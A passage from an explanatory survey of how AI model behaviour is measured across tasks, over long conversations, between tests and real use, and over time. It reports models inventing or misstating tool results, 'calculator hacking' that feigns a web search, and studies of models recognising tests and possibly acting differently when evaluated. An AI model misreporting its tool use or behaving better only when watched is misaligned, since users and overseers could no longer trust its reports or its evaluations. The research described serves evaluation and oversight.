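Five models ranked in the same order on all three tasks, while Grok 4 went from most aggressive with the drone to most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement only when they exclude Grok 4, a choice they could make only after seeing the results. Even so, chance is a poor explanation, because random rankings would put some group of five models in the same order across all three tasks less than once in 2,000 tries.

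The drone measure is the weakest of the three. The simulated wind pushes the drone left or right, but the measure counts moves up or down as cautious corrections, so it may partly record how a model steers around walls. Grok 4's reversal could therefore come from the measure as well as the model. Grok 4 was also less predictable within a task. When it saw similar levels of danger in patients, it chose its most common category only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

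The study does not fully rule out response bias either. In the patient task, the cautious answer was always a low number, so a model that favours low numbers would look careful. But the model answered with movements in the drone task and percentages in the investment task, so a single habit of answering is unlikely to produce the same order in all three tasks.

A stable rank also doesn't imply a stable level of caution. A model can remain the second most cautious of six while taking much bigger risks with money than with patients, if the others do too. The models also didn't keep their order on every aspect of risk-taking. How sharply a model changed its decisions as danger rose varied from task to task.

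In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) embedded the same choices in a news article, a Reddit post or another writing task. Models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across these contexts, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

### Personas in long conversations

An operator can give one system several behavioural profiles, so it also matters whether a model keeps the profile it is given. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. A neutral partner asked each model about its working day for 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three of the seven models, acting as observers, rated the conversation on a matching scale from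 0 to 36.

Models playing the high-symptom persona rated themselves at 28.2 after six turns and 28.4 after 18, while the observers' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the self-ratings stayed at 16.8 while the observers' ratings fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The low-symptom persona's ratings had almost no room to fall and barely changed. For the high-symptom persona, the observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

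The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the models still had the persona description when they filled in the questionnaire and could have taken the right answers from it. Models with no persona rated themselves at about 15, while observers rated them below 2. A habit of choosing middling answers would produce such a gap.

The reason the expression faded is less clear. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the models may drift towards average behaviour, that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave symptoms less chance to show, or that the raters may have judged long texts differently. Five psychologists agreed closely with the model raters on 20 short narratives, but they did not check the long conversations, where the model raters agreed less with one another as the turns went by. Repeating the study with fixed topics and showing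 raters only the latest turns would help to separate these explanations.

### Working habits across tasks

Agents leave a record of every step, so researchers can look for consistent traits without questioning the model. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analysed 9,191 attempts at programming tasks by six agents. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and number of errors, and trained a program to predict success from them. Two attempts count as similar if the same features pushed the prediction in the same direction. An agent built on Llama 405B scored 0.348 for repeated attempts at one task but only 0.071 across all its attempts, which were mostly at different tasks. It was somewhat consistent when repeating a task but had no common approach to programming tasks in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored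 about 0.8 on both measures.

The contrast between the two agents is weak evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The Llama agents also shared a scaffold that the others did not necessarily use, which may explain part of the difference. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the prediction program, the gap between the systems disappeared. They made this check only for the scores across tasks, so the drop within the Llama agent may or may not depend on the method too. Some drop is expected anyway, because different bugs require different steps.

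Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for working habits on a larger scale, in 27,803 records from 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 scaffolds. They adjusted for the average effects of task and scaffold and tested 318 features of the agents' actions and language. Of these, 179 were reproducible for the same model on the same type of task. Only 118 of those 179 also separated the models in a similar way across tasks, and 79 of the 118 accounted for enough of the difference between models to pass a final test.

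The habits that held across contexts were mostly about working style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, for example, announced a plan at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 tended to plan once, if at all, and then run long batches of commands. Big Five self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, as in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues. Self-reported extraversion correlated at just 0.07 with an energetic writing style.

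These habits are tendencies, and they vary a lot. The final test required only that differences between models account for 10% of the remaining variation in a feature. The highest figure for an action-based feature was 36%, so most of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model. The action labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them, and its agreement with a human annotator on a small sample was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language features are more reliable in this respect because they come from counting words.

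### Designing a test of a trait

A sound test of whether an agent is cautious would record what it does, for example how often it asks the user before taking a step that cannot be undone. A researcher can count this in several unrelated tasks, such as clearing out files, buying supplies and answering email.

The test also needs the equivalent of reverse-keyed items, so the step should be dangerous in half the cases and harmless and easy to undo in the other half. An agent that asks in 90% of dangerous cases and 85% of harmless ones has a habit of asking, while one that asks in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones is responding to the danger. If the agent chooses between labelled options, the cautious option should appear equally often under each label.

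Every trial should start in a new conversation, and any questionnaire should have its own, so that the agent's description of itself cannot influence its actions. If users will talk to the agent for hours, the researcher should also run trials late in long conversations, when a persona may have faded. The researcher should repeat each case to get a baseline. Even with these precautions, an agent that recognises the test may behave differently in real use.

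The researcher should report the results for each task before averaging them. If the gap between dangerous and harmless cases is 80 percentage points for files, 75 for purchases and 5 for email, the average is 53, which describes none of the three. The agent is cautious with files and purchases, but someone who wants it to handle email should not rely on that caution.

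## Comparing tests with real use, and earlier with later

An agent can pass every trial of a careful test and still behave differently with its users. Users may ask for things the test left out, the software around the model may differ, or the model may detect the test and change its behaviour in response.

Distribution shift, the mismatch in the parole example, can also arise between the inputs in a test and those a system later receives. It can change a score even when the system stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were primes, and half were composites picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The model called nearly every number composite, so it correctly classified 99.8% of the composites but only 2.4% of the primes. Its accuracy on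 this even mix was 51.1%.

About 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime. A model with the same habit would score about 89% on numbers picked at random from the range, but 2.4% on a test made up entirely of primes.

### Replaying real conversations

A test resembles real use more closely when its inputs come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, then labelled the replies. The researchers used the share of replies with a given label as the forecast rate of that misbehaviour.

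After the release, the team applied the same graders to the new model's replies to real users, so the study compares the same model in simulation and in real use. It covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing the results of a web search. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

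Across three releases and 20 categories, the predicted and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates for each category give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. On the score the team chose in advance, the simulation was no better overall than that assumption.

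The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For example, GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

### Separating the environment from the inputs

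The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 in real use. Williams and colleagues made three comparisons to trace such errors.

| Comparison, all with GPT-5.4 | What differs |
|---|---|
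| Simulation against real use, both with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release | Environment |
| Simulation with conversations from GPT-5.2's release against simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's | Inputs |
| Simulation with conversations from GPT-5.2's release against real use | Both |

The last row shows the error of the actual forecast. As a ratio, it equals the other two errors multiplied together, so those two can cancel out. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

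The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software than the one that served users, and they have since corrected this. The inputs mattered less here, but the releases were only months apart. A product with new tools could attract very different requests, which the study does not test.

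Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. The team had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network services.

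Outside researchers have neither the company's recent conversations nor the rates of misbehaviour observed after release. In place of the recent conversations, the team tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could make a rough forecast this way, but could not check it unless the company published the observed rates.

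### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The second instance labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, against 5.38% of production conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

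These figures show that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 behaved differently because of it. The detector read finished transcripts and answered a direct question, whereas the model doing the work may never have considered whether it was being tested. In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2 mentioned the possibility in its reasoning in only 1.2–26.8% of samples. A model that does notice may still behave the same way. Even if a model behaves better in tests than in use, the cause may not be that it recognised the tests, because the tasks usually differ too.

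Stronger evidence comes from changing what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task fixed. A researcher can insert or delete a remark about testing in the model's reasoning, or alter the internal activity associated with that belief, then count how often the behaviour occurs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews such experiments, which have had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing these remarks changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering internal activity had effects that differed between models in size and direction. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for each model and behaviour they study.

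Counting how often a model mentions being in a test gives only a minimum for its awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned two Claude models after they had finished their tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of them, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Examining a model's internal activity does not yet reliably reveal the awareness it leaves unstated. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

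It also helps to know whether a model recognises a test by its task or by its environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in a simulated environment. When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, not far above chance. Models were better at recognising a test when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so the task itself must have been a clue. Souly and colleagues argue that a model would be equally suspicious if such a task came up in real use. If so, the test is still a fair guide to how the model would handle that task.

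### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Drift is change over time in the behaviour of a system or service that keeps the same name. In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its launch in March. Chen and colleagues compared the versions from March and June, and news reports took their paper as confirmation. OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, so under a strict definition they were two systems, though users knew both as GPT-4.

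On the 1,000 numbers described above, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually answered just yes or no. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

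The first version of the paper, from July 2023, tested only primes and did not check whether the code was correct once the formatting marks were removed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the paper had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. They explained that a model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and that later, cheaper fine-tuning shapes which of those abilities it displays. They gave both versions of the model 500 composite numbers, found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and concluded that neither could really do the task.

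The revised paper, which added the composites and the cleaned-up code, supports Narayanan and Kapoor on programming. The evidence on primes is less one-sided, because the March version scored 84% on the mixed set, where always guessing "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor, and the March version could spot easy cases such as even numbers.

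Neither test shows that the June version had lost the ability, because it skipped the reasoning that had helped the March version, which scored only 59.6% when it wasn't asked to think step by step. To show a loss, someone would have had to get the June version to write out the steps and found that it still failed. But a programmer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly faced a real drop from 52% to 10%, whatever the cause.

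The paper also uses run-to-run variation as a baseline. GPT-3.5, the older model, changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When the team ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance accounts for only a small part of the difference. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some of them from wrong to right.

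### Detecting silent changes

Repeating a large benchmark every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check. It sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return on request. A token with a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and one with 40% has −0.92.

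Because of the rounding effects that make answers vary at temperature zero, these numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in an earlier and a later period, and then averages the absolute differences across tokens:

*S* = mean over tokens of |earlier average − later average|

If one token's average moves by 0.22 and another's by 0.10, *S* is 0.16. To judge whether a shift that large could be due to chance, the researcher pools all the requests, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives an *S* at least as large. In laboratory tests on five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a short multiple-choice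 benchmark.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

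No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two that the team contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. For this survey, the team replaced the random-split test with a stricter rule. *S* had to exceed 1.0, which means a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable, and be far above that endpoint's usual level. The count therefore probably misses many smaller changes of the kind the method found in the laboratory.

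The method detects a change but does not show how it affects users. In one case, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which the team attributes to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. New weights or different hardware can also raise *S*, and users might notice a large difference or none. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

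### A confirmed fault and variation within a release

Anthropic confirmed in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) that a bug degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The bugs affected the API as well as the chatbot and Claude Code.

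InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's later technical account of three faults in the systems that serve its models. One fault sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour. Even in that hour, a tester who sent five independent requests would have had a 42% chance of missing it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults had different symptoms on each, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

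The OpenAI study found that behaviour can also vary a good deal between releases. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week within a release with how much they changed from one release to the next. The weekly variation was larger for the median category, but the change between releases was larger for the categories that varied most.

This variation may have causes other than instability in the models themselves. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, and users' requests may have changed too. Small counts also add noise. The sample for GPT-5.2 works out at about 27,000 conversations a week, so a misbehaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would turn up only once or twice a week, and its measured rate could easily double by chance. Anyone who compares one week before a release with one week after may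 mistake such variation for an effect of the new model.

### Tracking one system over time

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies building on hosted models group their tests by risk, set a threshold for each group, and review any update that scores below a threshold. In a small manual trial, they ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is just as plausible.

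A sounder procedure would add more repeats and some controls:

1. Pin the version by choosing a dated model identifier where the provider offers one, and save the prompt, settings, tools and scaffold. Test the build that users receive. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code in 2026, two unrelated internal experiments made one of the bugs hard to reproduce, and the company now plans to have more of its staff use the public build.
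2. Fix the test set and the grading method, and keep the tests private so that they don't end up in training data. Set the threshold for each group of tests in advance.
3. Run every test repeatedly over several days to establish the normal variation. Even a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% takes at least 40 or so attempts on each side to detect.
4. Repeat the whole set on a schedule, at different times of day, because a fault may affect only some servers. Save every output with its date, time and model identifier. Where log probabilities are available, use them for cheap hourly checks, and run the full set early if they shift.
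5. Compare the results test by test as well as in total. With 20 groups of tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, one false alarm per round is normal, so repeat any group that falls below its threshold before acting on it.
6. If the decline persists, grade the old saved outputs again. If their grades have changed, the grader has drifted. Run the same tests on an open-weight model kept on one's own computer, too. If its score has also fallen, the likely cause is the test environment.

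A fixed set of tests will gradually stop resembling what users ask. Researchers can add a second set drawn from recent requests, with users' permission, and report its results separately. If the score falls on the recent requests but stays the same on the fixed set, the users' requests have probably changed and the system has not.
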